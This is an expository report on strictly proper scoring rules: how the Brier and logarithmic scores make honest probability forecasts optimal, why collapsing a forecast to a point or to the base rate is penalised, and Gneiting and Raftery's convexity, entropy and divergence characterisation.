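# Strictly proper scoring rules and why they stop forecasters gaining by collapsing their forecasts

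## Probabilistic forecasts, scores and collapse

A scoring rule is a formula for grading a probabilistic forecast once the outcome is known. Meteorologists built the early ones to check weather forecasts. Statisticians and economists later used them to compare forecasters and to find out what people really believe, and machine learning researchers also use them as training objectives. A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster can expect her best score only by reporting the probabilities she believes. Many sensible-looking ways to grade forecasts lack this property, and under some of them an unsure forecaster does better on average by pretending to be sure.

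### Predictive distributions

A predictive distribution assigns a probability to every possible outcome of one uncertain quantity. Whether it rains tomorrow has only two outcomes, so one number fixes the whole distribution. If the chance of rain is 70%, the chance of a dry day is 30%. Tomorrow's noon temperature in degrees Celsius can take any value on a scale, and a forecaster might describe it with a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This is written N(0, 1), where the second number is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. This forecast puts about 68% of the probability between −1 and 1 and about 95% between −2 and 2.

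A point forecast of "zero degrees" leaves out how uncertain the temperature is, which people need to know. Suppose a gardener loses her plants at −3 degrees. The chance of that is roughly one in 700 if the standard deviation is 1 and about one in six if it is 3, but the point forecast is zero in both cases. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, start from the idea that forecasts should be probability distributions because they reduce uncertainty but generally do not eliminate it.

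### Scores, expected and realised

A scoring rule is a function S(P, y) that gives a penalty to the forecast P when the outcome y occurs. For rain, let p be the stated probability, and let y be 1 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. The best-known rule is the squared error (p − y)², called the Brier score, which goes back to *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950). A forecast of 70% gets a penalty of 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it does not. For the temperature forecast, one option is the logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability density that the forecaster gave to the value that occurred. The penalty for N(0, 1) is then 0.92 if the temperature is exactly 0, 1.42 if it is 1 and 2.92 if it is 2.

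Before the outcome is known, a forecaster can only judge a report by its average score over the possible outcomes. The expected score S(P, Q) is the average penalty for reporting P when outcomes come from the distribution Q. The calculation is the same whether Q represents the forecaster's own belief or the process that generates the outcomes. If a forecaster believes there is a 70% chance of rain and says so, her expected Brier score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she claims to be certain of rain, it is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30, which is worse. If the penalty is instead the absolute difference between p and y, her expected score is 0.42 when she reports 70% and 0.30 when she claims certainty, so she does better by misreporting her belief.

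Expected scores can't be observed, so people compare forecasters by a realised average, the sum of the penalties over n forecasts divided by n. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, describe the usual practice of computing this average for each competitor on the same outcomes and preferring the lower one. When n is small, luck can put the worse forecaster ahead. On any single day, the forecaster who bluffs "certain rain" beats the honest 70% forecaster whenever it rains, which is 70% of the time. Over ten independent days, the bluff still wins with probability about 15% (it needs at most one dry day). Over a hundred days, its chance is far below one in a thousand. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, examines luck versus skill through the football prediction tournaments that the mathematics department at York runs, in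 which everyone submits probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss for each match.

A score can be a reward or a penalty. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, the paper behind most of the modern theory, treat scores as rewards that a forecaster wants to maximise. Their condition for honesty to be a best policy is S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q); with penalties, the inequality becomes S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q). Waghmare and Ziegel report that most of the more recent literature has switched to penalties, and they concede that "loss function" might then be the better name. This report uses penalties from here on, so lower scores are better and results from Gneiting and Raftery appear with their signs changed. Some authors also write the outcome before the forecast, which makes it easy to misread which distribution is the forecast in an expected score.

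### Calibration and sharpness

Forecasts are calibrated when their stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days, it should rain on about seventy of them. Forecasters are often poorly calibrated. Brier tabulated 85 rain forecasts and found that it rained only half the time when forecasters had put the chance at 80% or more, and 7% of the time when they had put it below 20%. The forecasts were still informative, since rain was more frequent when the stated probability was higher, but Brier concluded that the scale needed adjusting.

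Calibration is a little harder to check for a quantity like temperature, because each day has a different forecast distribution and only one observed value. The standard method is the probability integral transform, which calculates how much probability each forecast placed at or below the value that occurred. If the forecasts match the process that generates the outcomes, these numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a tenth of the outcomes fall in the lowest tenth of their forecast distributions, another tenth in the next, and so on.

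A forecaster can pass this check while ignoring the current weather. Gneiting and colleagues simulated a world in which, at each step, nature draws a number μ from N(0, 1) and then draws the outcome from N(μ, 1). Here μ represents all the information that today's atmosphere contains about tomorrow. An ideal forecaster knows μ and issues N(μ, 1), so on a day when μ is 0 she issues exactly the temperature forecast described above. A "climatological" forecaster ignores μ and issues N(0, 2) every day, which is the long-run distribution of all outcomes. Over 10,000 rounds, both produced an essentially flat histogram. So did two other forecasters whose forecasts contained deliberate errors. The check could not distinguish the forecaster who knew μ from the one who ignored it, and any metric that measures only calibration can fail in the same way.

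The ideal and the climatological forecaster differ in sharpness, which is how concentrated their predictive distributions are. The interval that holds the central 90% of the probability is 3.3 degrees wide for the ideal forecaster and 4.7 for the climatological one. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, not the outcomes, and it does not make a forecast good on its own, since the sharpest possible forecast puts all the probability on one value. Gneiting and colleagues therefore set the aim as maximising sharpness subject to calibration, which means preferring the most concentrated of the forecasts that agree with the observations. They conjectured that this aim is equivalent to finding the ideal forecast, but said they were stating the conjecture loosely, because it depends on how strong a form of calibration one demands. None of the three main forms they define is strong enough alone,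 so the principle works better as a goal than as a test. Proper scoring rules, as they note, address calibration and sharpness together, which is a large part of their appeal for ranking forecasters.

### Two senses of collapse

In Bayesian statistics, a prior is the distribution someone holds before seeing some data, and a posterior is the distribution she holds afterwards. A forecaster who has studied this morning's charts and settled on N(0, 1) for tomorrow's noon temperature holds a posterior (strictly, a posterior predictive distribution, because it concerns a future observation). "Collapse" can mean two different things here.

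Collapse to a point replaces a spread-out distribution with one concentrated on a single value. The temperature forecast becomes "exactly 0", and the 70% chance of rain becomes 100%. The forecaster discards the spread, which expressed her uncertainty. This is the main sense of collapse here, and the one that can help a forecaster gain under a badly chosen score.

Collapse to the base rate gives every case the same overall distribution, which discards the information about the case at hand. The temperature forecast becomes N(0, 2) every day, and the rain forecast becomes the long-run frequency of rain. The variance of the temperature forecast rises from 1 to 2, whereas collapse to a point reduces it to 0. As the simulation showed, base-rate forecasts can be perfectly calibrated, and then their only fault is that they are vague. Forecasts collapsed to a point are as sharp as possible but usually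 wrong.

Brier's paper gives an example of ten real forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions. His original score adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and is double the (p − y)² used above. The actual forecasts scored 0.19. Saying 30% every time would have scored 0.42. Saying "no rain" with certainty every time would have scored 0.60, because each of the three wet days scores the full 2 points. Brier warned against the last policy in particular, writing that a forecaster who puts down only "zeros and unities" without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself". He thought a forecaster with no skill should give the climatological probabilities (the base rates), and one who knows more should depart from them. That seems right, and it means that a base-rate forecast counts as a collapse only when the forecaster had better information.

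The phrase "posterior collapse" is common in machine learning, where it usually means something closer to the base-rate kind. It describes variational autoencoders, which are neural networks with two parts. An encoder maps each input x, such as an image, to a probability distribution over hidden or "latent" variables z, and a decoder is trained to rebuild the input from a sample of z. The model also has a prior p(z), its distribution for z before any input arrives. *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (2019) defines collapse as the state in which the encoder's learned posterior and the model's true posterior both equal the prior for every x. All inputs then get the same distribution, so z carries no information about them. *λ-VAE* (2026) also allows for partial collapse, and treats collapse as complete when the mutual information between data and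 latent variables (how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other) falls to about zero. *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability* (2023) proves that the model's exact posterior equals the prior if and only if the latent variables are non-identifiable, meaning that changing them leaves the probability of the data unchanged.

The likeness to base-rate forecasting is limited. A forecast of tomorrow's temperature can be scored once the temperature is measured, but there is no outcome against which to score the encoder's distribution because nobody observes a latent variable.

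Usage is not settled even within machine learning. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (2026) proposes "latent variable collapse" as a better name for what happens in autoencoders. *An Analysis of Posterior Collapse, Parameterization and Initialization in Variational Deep Gaussian Processes* (2026) distinguishes posterior collapse from mode collapse, where an approximation fits only some of the peaks of the true posterior, and from the tendency of such approximations to understate the variance. Both of those faults make a distribution too narrow, so they are closer to collapse to a point. *Weak Diffusion Priors Can Still Achieve Strong Inverse-Problem Performance* (2026) uses "posterior collapse" for a posterior that concentrates on one component of a mixture, which is also a narrowing, so readers have to check which way the distribution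 moved when they see the phrase.

### From Brier to Gneiting and Raftery

Weather forecasters attached degrees of confidence to their forecasts well before there was an agreed way to grade them; the articles that Brier cites go back to 1906. In 1950 Brier, then at the US Weather Bureau, complained that verification schemes tempted forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system", since it is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect the score than to work out the weather. He offered his squared score as a scheme that would not distort forecasts in this way. Waghmare and Ziegel credit him as the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". His three-page paper gives no general definition of such a score, but it does state that, among forecasts that never change from one occasion to the next, the observed frequencies score best. I. J. Good approached the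 problem from the theory of rational choice. *Rational Decisions* (1952, reprinted 1992), based on his September 1951 lecture to the Royal Statistical Society, suggested a method for encouraging people to make accurate probability estimates and connected it with information theory. The logarithmic score goes back to this paper. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, John McCarthy (1981) described his own 1956 paper as being about how to pay a weatherman so that he will tell you his actual subjective probabilities. He added that a colleague had found an error in the case of just two possible weathers, and that he had lost interest before understanding it. Waghmare and Ziegel regard the 1956 paper as the first clear statement of propriety in its modern sense.

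The word "proper" apparently came later, from Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy in 1968, according to Gneiting and Raftery. In 1971 Leonard Savage used such scores as a foundation for the theory of subjective probability, in which a probability is a person's degree of belief. McCarthy had characterised the proper scores for quantities with finitely many outcomes, and Arlo Hendrickson and Robert Buehler extended his result to probability densities on the real line, also in 1971. Gneiting and Raftery covered general outcome spaces in a 2005 technical report, which the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* published in 2007. Among forecasting platforms, Good Judgment Open now grades its users with the Brier score and Metaculus with the logarithmic score. Strictly proper scores also serve as loss functions because, as *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs*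 (2026) explains, minimising the average score over the data pushes a model's distribution towards the distribution that the data came from.

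## What proper and strictly proper mean

Suppose a forecaster believes the distribution Q and reports the distribution P. A scoring rule is proper if

S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for all P and Q in a given class of distributions.

A proper rule is strictly proper if the two sides of the inequality are equal only when P = Q. Honest reporting is then the forecaster's only best policy, whereas under a rule that is merely proper, other reports may do equally well. A rule is improper if, for even one belief, some other report has a lower expected penalty than the honest one.

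Du (2020) points out in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* that strict propriety is a property of the formula alone, so one can check it without assuming that outcomes come from any "true" distribution. Waghmare and Ziegel call two rules equivalent if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a term that depends only on the outcome, since neither the multiplication nor the added term affects which report is best. The doubling in Brier's original score therefore doesn't affect whether it is strictly proper.

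The definition has to specify a class of distributions because a rule can be strictly proper on one class and not on a larger one. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a common score for real-valued quantities, is proper for every distribution on the real line, but Gneiting and Raftery state its strict propriety only for distributions with a finite mean. If a forecaster believes a heavy-tailed distribution with no finite mean, every report has an infinite expected CRPS, so the honest report does no better than any other. The logarithmic score has a different restriction, which is that for a quantity like temperature it needs a probability density, and the forecast "exactly 0 degrees" does not have one.

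### The Brier and logarithmic scores

For rain there are no such complications, and a few lines of algebra show that both scores are strictly proper. Let q be the chance of rain that the forecaster believes and p the chance she reports. Under the Brier score she pays (1 − p)² with probability q and p² with probability 1 − q, so her expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

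The term q(1 − q) does not involve p, so her report cannot change it. The term (p − q)² is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so the rule is strictly proper. A misreport raises her expected penalty by the square of its distance from her belief. If her belief is 70%, reporting it gives an expected penalty of 0.21, and reporting 100% instead adds 0.3² = 0.09.

Under the logarithmic score her expected penalty is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope with respect to p is

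(p − q) / (p(1 − p)).

For any q strictly between 0 and 1, the slope is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it, so the expected penalty falls until p reaches q and rises afterwards. If she is certain of rain, she expects no penalty for reporting 100% and a positive penalty for any other report. If she believes the chance of rain is 70% and reports 70%, her expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.3 × 1.204, or about 0.61. If she reports 100% instead, the penalty is zero if it rains and infinite if it doesn't, so her 30% belief in a dry day makes her expected penalty infinite.

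The table gives the expected penalties when the same forecaster, who still believes 70%, reports other probabilities. The last column is the zero-one score, which counts wrong classifications.

| Reported chance of rain | Brier | Logarithmic | Zero-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 51% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| 99% | 0.29 | 1.39 | 0.30 |
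| 100% | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

### Rewarded, free and penalised collapse

An improper rule can reward a forecaster for collapsing her forecast to a point, as the absolute error |p − y| does in the rain example. Other improper rules reward different misreports. *Properization* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2018) discusses the squared error divided by the forecast's own variance, under which a forecaster can always lower her expected penalty by claiming to be less sure than she is.

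A rule that is proper but not strictly proper never rewards collapse, but it may not penalize it either. The best-known example is the zero-one score. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, define it for yes-or-no events as a penalty of 1 if the forecast was above 50% and the event did not happen, or below 50% and it did. A forecast of exactly 50% gets ½, and any other forecast gets 0. The average of these penalties is the misclassification rate, which is one minus the classification accuracy. As the table shows, reports of 51% and 100% have the same expected penalty as the honest 70%. No report has a lower one, so the forecaster can't gain by misreporting, but she can claim certainty without increasing her expected penalty. It increases if she reports a probability on the wrong side of 50%.

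The zero-one score suits a user for whom a false alarm is as bad as a missed event. Dimitriadis and colleagues interpret the score as that user's loss. This user acts whenever the chance is above 50%, so forecasts of 51% and 100% lead her to the same action. A gardener who would cover her plants at a 10% chance of frost needs to know more than which side of 50% the forecast is on.

For temperature, the squared error of the forecast mean leaves collapse free in a similar way. The penalty is (y − μ)², where μ is the mean of the reported distribution. Lindgren (2026), in *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment*, shows by expanding the square that its expected value is

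(variance of Q) + (mean of P − mean of Q)².

The score does not depend on the spread of the reported distribution P. A forecaster who believes N(0, 1) expects a penalty of 1 whether she reports N(0, 1), "exactly 0", or a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. Her expected penalty rises only if she reports a different mean. Lindgren describes the score as proper and "targeting" the expectation.

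The Brier score is also a squared error of the mean, because the mean of a yes-or-no forecast, coded as 1 and 0, is p, the probability of yes. It is strictly proper because p determines the whole distribution, so a forecaster can't report the right mean with the wrong spread. A temperature forecaster can do that without changing the score, so the same formula is proper for temperature but not strictly proper.

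Lindgren's simulation shows that a model with the wrong variance can look only slightly worse on squared error but much worse on another score. He generated data in which both the mean and the variance depended on a variable x, fitted models to 20 observations and tested them on 2,000 more. The average squared error was 6.68 for the true model, 6.99 for a fitted model that let both vary, and 7.39 for one that wrongly held the variance constant. On the Dawid–Sebastiani score, which for normal forecasts is equivalent to the logarithmic score, the same three models had 1.08, 1.51 and 4.82.

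Under a strictly proper rule, a forecaster who is unsure always gets a worse expected score by collapsing her forecast. If her belief about the temperature is N(0, 1), her expected logarithmic score, where lower is better, is 1.42 for an honest report, 2.23 if she halves the standard deviation and about 49 if she cuts it to a tenth. Strict propriety does not determine how large this penalty is. In *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, Merkle and Steyvers (2013) describe a strictly proper rule for yes-or-no events that they call "practically non-strict". It is so flat over much of its range that someone who always says 85% gets practically the same score as someone who always says 50%.

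### Is accuracy improper?

Frank Harrell, a biostatistician at Vanderbilt University, called classification accuracy "an improper scoring rule" in a 2017 blog post, *damage caused by classification*. He simulated 400 subjects, 57% of whom had the outcome, with strong effects of age and sex. He then fitted models that used age, sex, both or neither, and classified subjects as positive if their predicted probability was above 50%. The most accurate model ignored sex. Brehmer and Gneiting replied that the zero-one score is proper, "contrary to recent claims of impropriety in the blogosphere", though not strictly proper, but they agreed with Harrell that it has serious limitations.

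Brehmer and Gneiting are right about the definition. Harrell's post describes a proper rule as one that is optimal when the forecast probabilities equal the true ones. Accuracy meets that condition, because no classifier with the same information is right more often on average than one that uses the true probabilities. In his simulation, a worse model had higher accuracy in one sample of 400. That is a good reason to distrust accuracy for choosing models, but it does not show that a forecaster could expect to gain by misreporting.

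The post now appears as *Damage Caused by Classification Accuracy and Other Discontinuous Improper Accuracy Scoring Rules* (2017), and the sentence now reads "not a strictly proper scoring rule". The title still includes "Improper", and Harrell's companion post, *Classification vs. Prediction* (2017), still calls the proportion classified correctly an improper score.

Some writers say "proper" when they mean "strictly proper". *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to uncertainty in neural networks, includes uniqueness in its definition of a proper rule. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) does the same and says that accuracy is not proper, which is correct under that definition. Du lists the root mean squared error among "nonproper" rules and then explains that it is not strictly proper. So when a text calls a metric "not proper", it helps to check whether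 forecasters can gain by misreporting or merely lose nothing by it.

Accuracy also needs a sensible rule for ties. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (Ahmadian, 2026) distinguishes several conventions. One counts a forecast as correct whenever the true outcome is among those tied for the highest probability. Under that convention, a forecaster could say 50% every day and never be wrong, so accuracy would be improper. Counting every tie as wrong also fails, because someone who believes 50% would do better to say 51%. Giving a 50% forecast half credit avoids both problems, as does picking one of the tied outcomes by a fixed order.

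*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* reviews practice at three machine learning conferences and finds that accuracy is still one of the two dominant metrics. In December 2025, Lorentzen proposed in *SLEP025* that scikit-learn, a Python machine learning library, replace accuracy with a rescaled Brier score as its default score for classifiers. He argued that accuracy is not strictly proper and that the default had encouraged people to use it without thinking. The proposal was rejected.

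### Single outcomes and mistaken beliefs

Propriety concerns expected scores, so an honest forecast, or a correct classification, can still get the worse score on a particular occasion. Ahmadian discusses an example with three possible outcomes, scored by Brier's original sum of squares. A forecast of 34%, 33% and 33% scores 0.653 if the first outcome occurs. A forecast of 51%, 49% and 0% scores 0.520 if the second outcome occurs, which is better even though the forecast gave the first outcome the highest probability.

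Ahmadian adds a fixed misclassification penalty to the Brier score so that every correct classification scores better than every incorrect one. With three outcomes, any penalty above 1/6 is enough. The combined score is still strictly proper if it handles ties suitably, because misreporting can't lower the expected penalty and always raises the expected Brier score. The original ordering wasn't obviously a fault, since the forecaster classified as incorrect had given 49% to the outcome that happened, while the one classified as correct had given it only 34%.

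Under a strictly proper rule, a forecaster expects her best score from reporting what she believes, but her belief may be wrong. Suppose she believes the chance of rain is 70%, but it rains on only 40% of such days. Her honest reports then have an average Brier score of 0.33, not the 0.21 she expects, and a dishonest 50% would have scored better, at 0.25. She could not have known this without changing her belief. The rule removes a reason to collapse a forecast, but it can't prevent overconfidence, and a forecaster who is sincerely certain of rain gets the same penalties as one who only claims to be.

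A strictly proper rule gives forecasters a reason to find out more. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) cites a result by Holzmann and Eulert about two forecasters who both make optimal use of what they know. If one has all the other's information and something extra, she gets a better expected score under any strictly proper rule. For example, the calibration check could not distinguish the ideal temperature forecaster from the climatological one, but the ideal forecaster has the better expected logarithmic score, 1.42 compared with 1.77.

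### When proper scores disagree

Different strictly proper scores can rank two mistaken forecasters differently, a case that Holzmann and Eulert's result does not cover. Du gives a simple example in which outcomes come from N(0, 1), one forecast is too wide and the other is too narrow by the same factor. With standard deviations of 2 and ½, for instance, the wide forecast has the better expected logarithmic score (1.74 against 2.23), but the narrow one has the better expected CRPS (0.61 against 0.66); lower is better for both. The two forecasts tie under the spherical score, another strictly proper rule. All three scores rank the correct forecast, N(0, 1), first, as they must. Du warns against concluding from this example that any of these scores favours wide or narrow forecasts in general.

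Waghmare and Ziegel note that such disagreements persist even with infinitely many observations, and they see no alternative to choosing a score that suits the application.

The Brier, logarithmic and spherical scores always rank forecasters the same way on a single question with two possible answers, as Bickel (2007) explains in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*. Their rankings can differ when a question has more possible answers or when scores are averaged over several questions. Bickel looked at five years of a Stanford exam in which 1,030 students had assigned probabilities to multiple-choice answers. For total exam scores, the rank correlation between the quadratic (Brier) and logarithmic scores was 0.991, where 1 means identical rankings.

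Merkle and Steyvers found much less agreement between the Brier and logarithmic scores of ten members of the public who had each forecast the same 21 world events. The rank correlation was only 0.15. One forecaster came third under the Brier score and last under the logarithmic score because they tended to give extreme probabilities, some of which were wrong. Ten people is a small sample, and the Stanford students knew that their exam used the logarithmic score, which may have taught them to avoid extreme answers.

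How to treat extreme forecasts is a matter of judgement. Dimitriadis and colleagues compare four sets of solar flare forecasts using scores for which lower is better. The Korean Space Weather Agency beats Trinity College Dublin on the Brier score, 0.184 to 0.193. On the logarithmic score, Trinity has 0.587 and the Korean agency has infinity, because giving zero probability to even one event that happens makes the average infinite. The economist Reinhard Selten, whom they quote, thought it unacceptable to treat such a forecast as "an unforgivable sin". Du, by contrast, recommends always including the logarithmic score, partly because it depends only on the probability given to what happened.

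Sometimes the choice of proper score doesn't affect which forecaster ranks higher. Under mild technical conditions, every proper score for a yes-or-no event is a weighted sum of simple scores like the zero-one score, each with its own threshold in place of 50%. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the logarithmic score puts far more weight on those near 0% and 100%, so the two can rank forecasters differently. But if one forecaster has a lower average penalty at every threshold, she ranks higher under every proper score. Dimitriadis and colleagues found this in the solar flare data, where the forecasts from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration beat the Korean ones under every proper score.

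## Gneiting and Raftery's framework: convexity, entropy and divergence

Minimising the expected penalty, as in the rain examples, settles only whether one particular formula is proper. Gneiting and Raftery's main theorem shows what the proper formulas have in common and how to find new ones, by pairing each proper rule with a curve. They work with rewards, for which the curve is convex, meaning that a straight line between two of its points never runs below it. Using penalties instead flips the curve upside down, so it is concave and the line never runs above it.

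### Entropy and divergence

The curve plots an honest forecaster's expected penalty against her belief. Its name is the entropy of the score, H(Q) = S(Q, Q). For rain, the Brier score has H(q) = q(1 − q), which is 0 if she is certain either way and peaks at 0.25 if she believes 50%. The logarithmic score has

H(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q),

which is the Shannon entropy of information theory and peaks at 0.69. Entropy measures how uncertain the forecaster is, in the units of the score.

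If she believes Q but reports P, her expected penalty changes by the divergence, d(P, Q) = S(P, Q) − S(Q, Q). Therefore

S(P, Q) = H(Q) + d(P, Q).

Her report has no effect on H(Q), so the divergence is her entire expected loss from misreporting. A rule is proper if the divergence is never negative, and strictly proper if it is also zero only for the honest report. If a proper rule has a smooth entropy curve, that curve alone determines both the divergence and the score.

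### A curve and its tangent lines

With a yes-or-no event, one can see why in a picture. Fix a report p and let the belief q vary. The expected penalty is

q S(p, 1) + (1 − q) S(p, 0),

which is a straight line in q. It starts at height S(p, 0) when q = 0 and ends at height S(p, 1) when q = 1. Each possible report has its own line. Under the Brier score, the line for a report of 70% falls from 0.49 to 0.09, and the line for a report of 100% falls from 1 to 0.

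A forecaster who believes q wants the report whose line is lowest at q. Under a proper rule, the honest report's line is among the lowest there, so the curve H follows the lower edge of all the lines. This edge is concave because, as q increases, each line that becomes the lowest has a smaller slope than the one before. The line for a report p meets the edge at q = p and never passes below it, so it is a tangent to the curve.

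A forecaster who claims certainty doesn't change her belief, so she stays at the same horizontal position instead of moving to the right-hand end of the curve, where the expected penalty is zero. At q = 0.7, the Brier curve has height 0.21 and the line for a report of 100% has height 0.30. Collapsing her forecast therefore raises her expected penalty by 0.09, which is the divergence.

### The theorem and its proof

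For quantities with more than two outcomes, the curve becomes a surface over all the distributions in the class, and a tangent becomes a function h_P(y) of the outcome. Write E_Q for the average when outcomes come from Q. The function h_P is a tangent to H at P (the technical term is "supergradient") if

H(P) + E_Q h_P − E_P h_P ≥ H(Q) for every Q in the class.

The theorem, in the penalty form that Waghmare and Ziegel give, is that a regular scoring rule is proper if and only if there is a concave function H with

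S(P, y) = H(P) + h_P(y) − E_P h_P,

where h_P is a tangent to H at P. The rule is strictly proper if and only if H is strictly concave, which means that it has no straight stretches. "Regular" means that an honest forecaster's expected penalty is finite and that no misreport has an expected penalty of minus infinity. A misreport may have an expected penalty of plus infinity, so the infinite penalties of the logarithmic score do no harm. The class of distributions must also contain every mixture of its members.

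To get from the curve to the score, average the formula for S(P, y) over outcomes from Q:

S(P, Q) = H(P) + E_Q h_P − E_P h_P.

By the tangent inequality, the right-hand side is at least H(Q). Setting P = Q gives S(Q, Q) = H(Q). Therefore S(P, Q) ≥ S(Q, Q), so the scoring rule is proper.

To get from the score to the curve, suppose S is proper and define H(Q) as S(Q, Q). Let M be a mixture that equals P with probability λ and Q with probability 1 − λ. The expected penalty for reporting M when M is true splits into two parts:

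H(M) = λ S(M, P) + (1 − λ) S(M, Q) ≥ λ H(P) + (1 − λ) H(Q).

The inequality holds because reporting M can't give a better expected score than reporting P when P is true, or than reporting Q when Q is true. So H is concave. The score also gives a tangent to H at P. Let h_P(y) = S(P, y). Then E_P h_P = H(P), so the left-hand side of the tangent inequality reduces to S(P, Q), which is at least H(Q) because the score is proper.

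The same steps show that a proper rule is strictly proper exactly when H is not straight between any two distinct forecasts. If H is straight between P and Q, the inequality for the mixture is an equality, so S(M, P) must equal H(P). A forecaster who believes P can then report M and get the same expected score, so the rule isn't strictly proper. Conversely, if a forecaster who believes Q can report a different P and get the same expected score, the tangent to H at P also touches H at Q. A concave function that meets one of its tangents at two points is straight between them.

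Strict concavity also explains why extra information improves a forecaster's expected score, as Holzmann and Eulert found. Suppose half the days of a certain kind have a 50% chance of rain and half have a 90% chance, so it rains on 70% of them overall. A forecaster who can't tell them apart reports 70% and expects a Brier score of 0.21. One who can tell them apart expects the average of 0.25 and 0.09, which is 0.17. If she ignores what she knows and reports 70% every time, the divergence adds 0.2² = 0.04 to her expected score each day, bringing it back to 0.21. Under the logarithmic score, the average loss from collapsing to the base rate equals the mutual information between what the forecaster knew and the outcome. For the climatological temperature forecaster, this loss is 0.35.

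Border notes in *Convexity and incentive design* that McCarthy stated an earlier version of the theorem in 1956 without proving it. Hendrickson and Buehler supplied the proof in 1971, according to *Compatible Weighted Proper Scoring Rules* (2013). Savage called one of his formulas "figurative", and Gneiting and Raftery gave a rigorous version that also allows infinite penalties.

### From curves to scores

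Savage's version for a yes-or-no event is the easiest to use. The tangent at p has slope H′(p). Following it to q = 1 gives the penalty if the event happens, and following it back to q = 0 gives the penalty if it doesn't:

S(p, 1) = H(p) + (1 − p) H′(p)

S(p, 0) = H(p) − p H′(p).

Take H(p) = p(1 − p), whose slope is 1 − 2p. Then

S(p, 1) = p(1 − p) + (1 − p)(1 − 2p) = (1 − p)²

S(p, 0) = p(1 − p) − p(1 − 2p) = p²,

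which is the Brier score. If H is the Shannon entropy instead, the slope is ln((1 − p)/p). In S(p, 1) the terms in ln(1 − p) cancel and leave −ln p, and in S(p, 0) the terms in ln p cancel and leave −ln(1 − p). This is the logarithmic score. As p approaches 1 the slope goes to minus infinity, so the tangent at certainty is vertical. That is the geometric reason why a forecaster who claims certainty while believing anything less has an infinite expected penalty.

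Any other concave curve can serve as a starting point. The half-ellipse H(p) = √(p(1 − p)) gives a penalty of ½√((1 − p)/p) if it rains and ½√(p/(1 − p)) if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% and reports 70% gets a penalty of 0.33 if it rains and 0.76 if it doesn't, and expects 0.46 on average. The curve has no straight stretches, which is enough to show that the score is strictly proper without minimising the expected penalty.

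For the zero-one score, H(p) is the smaller of p and 1 − p, a tent-shaped curve that peaks at ½ when p = ½. Every report above 50% has the same tangent, the right-hand side of the tent, so a forecaster who believes 70% can report 100% without changing the expected penalty. At the peak, the tangent can have any slope between −1 and 1. The horizontal tangent gives a penalty of ½ whatever happens, which is the half-credit convention for ties. The tangents with slopes −1 and 1 treat a 50% forecast as a forecast of "rain" and "no rain" respectively. Every choice gives a proper score. A rule that never penalises a tie replaces the tangent with a line at height zero, which lies underneath the tent, so forecasters can exploit it by reporting 50%.

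### The price of a misreport

Since the price of a misreport is the gap between a tangent and the curve, one can write it using H alone:

d(p, q) = H(p) + (q − p) H′(p) − H(q).

Gaps of this kind are Bregman divergences, and people who study optimisation use them as a substitute for distance. For the Brier score the formula simplifies to (p − q)². When there are more than two categories, Brier's original sum gives the squared Euclidean distance between the two lists of probabilities. For the logarithmic score the divergence is

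d(p, q) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is information theory's standard measure of how badly one distribution stands in for another.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence has a simple form for the temperature forecast as well. If a forecaster believes N(0, 1) and reports a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation s, the price is

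ln s + 1/(2s²) − ½.

As s shrinks to zero, the term 1/(2s²) dominates and her expected loss in score grows without limit, so this score heavily penalizes her for coming close to a point forecast.

Bregman divergences differ from ordinary distances because swapping the belief and the report usually changes the expected loss from misreporting. Under the logarithmic score, this loss is 0.78 for a forecaster who believes 70% and reports 99%, but 0.31 for one who believes 99% and reports 70%. Under the Brier score, it is 0.08 in both cases. Gneiting and Raftery attribute to Savage the result that, for a yes-or-no event, a symmetric divergence must be a linear function of (p − q)². An honest report has zero divergence, so the constant term must be zero, which leaves only multiples of the Brier divergence for anyone who wants to penalise overconfidence and underconfidence of the same size equally.

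Building a score from a chosen distance between distributions usually doesn't give a proper scoring rule. Waghmare and Ziegel consider the φ-divergences, a large family that includes the Hellinger and total variation distances, and report that only the Kullback–Leibler divergence corresponds to a proper scoring rule. For example, the total variation distance for a yes-or-no event is |p − q|. For the score to be proper, H(q) + |p − q| would have to be a straight line in q for every report p. But |p − q| has a corner at q = p, so H would need an opposite corner of the same size at every point, which is impossible for a concave curve.

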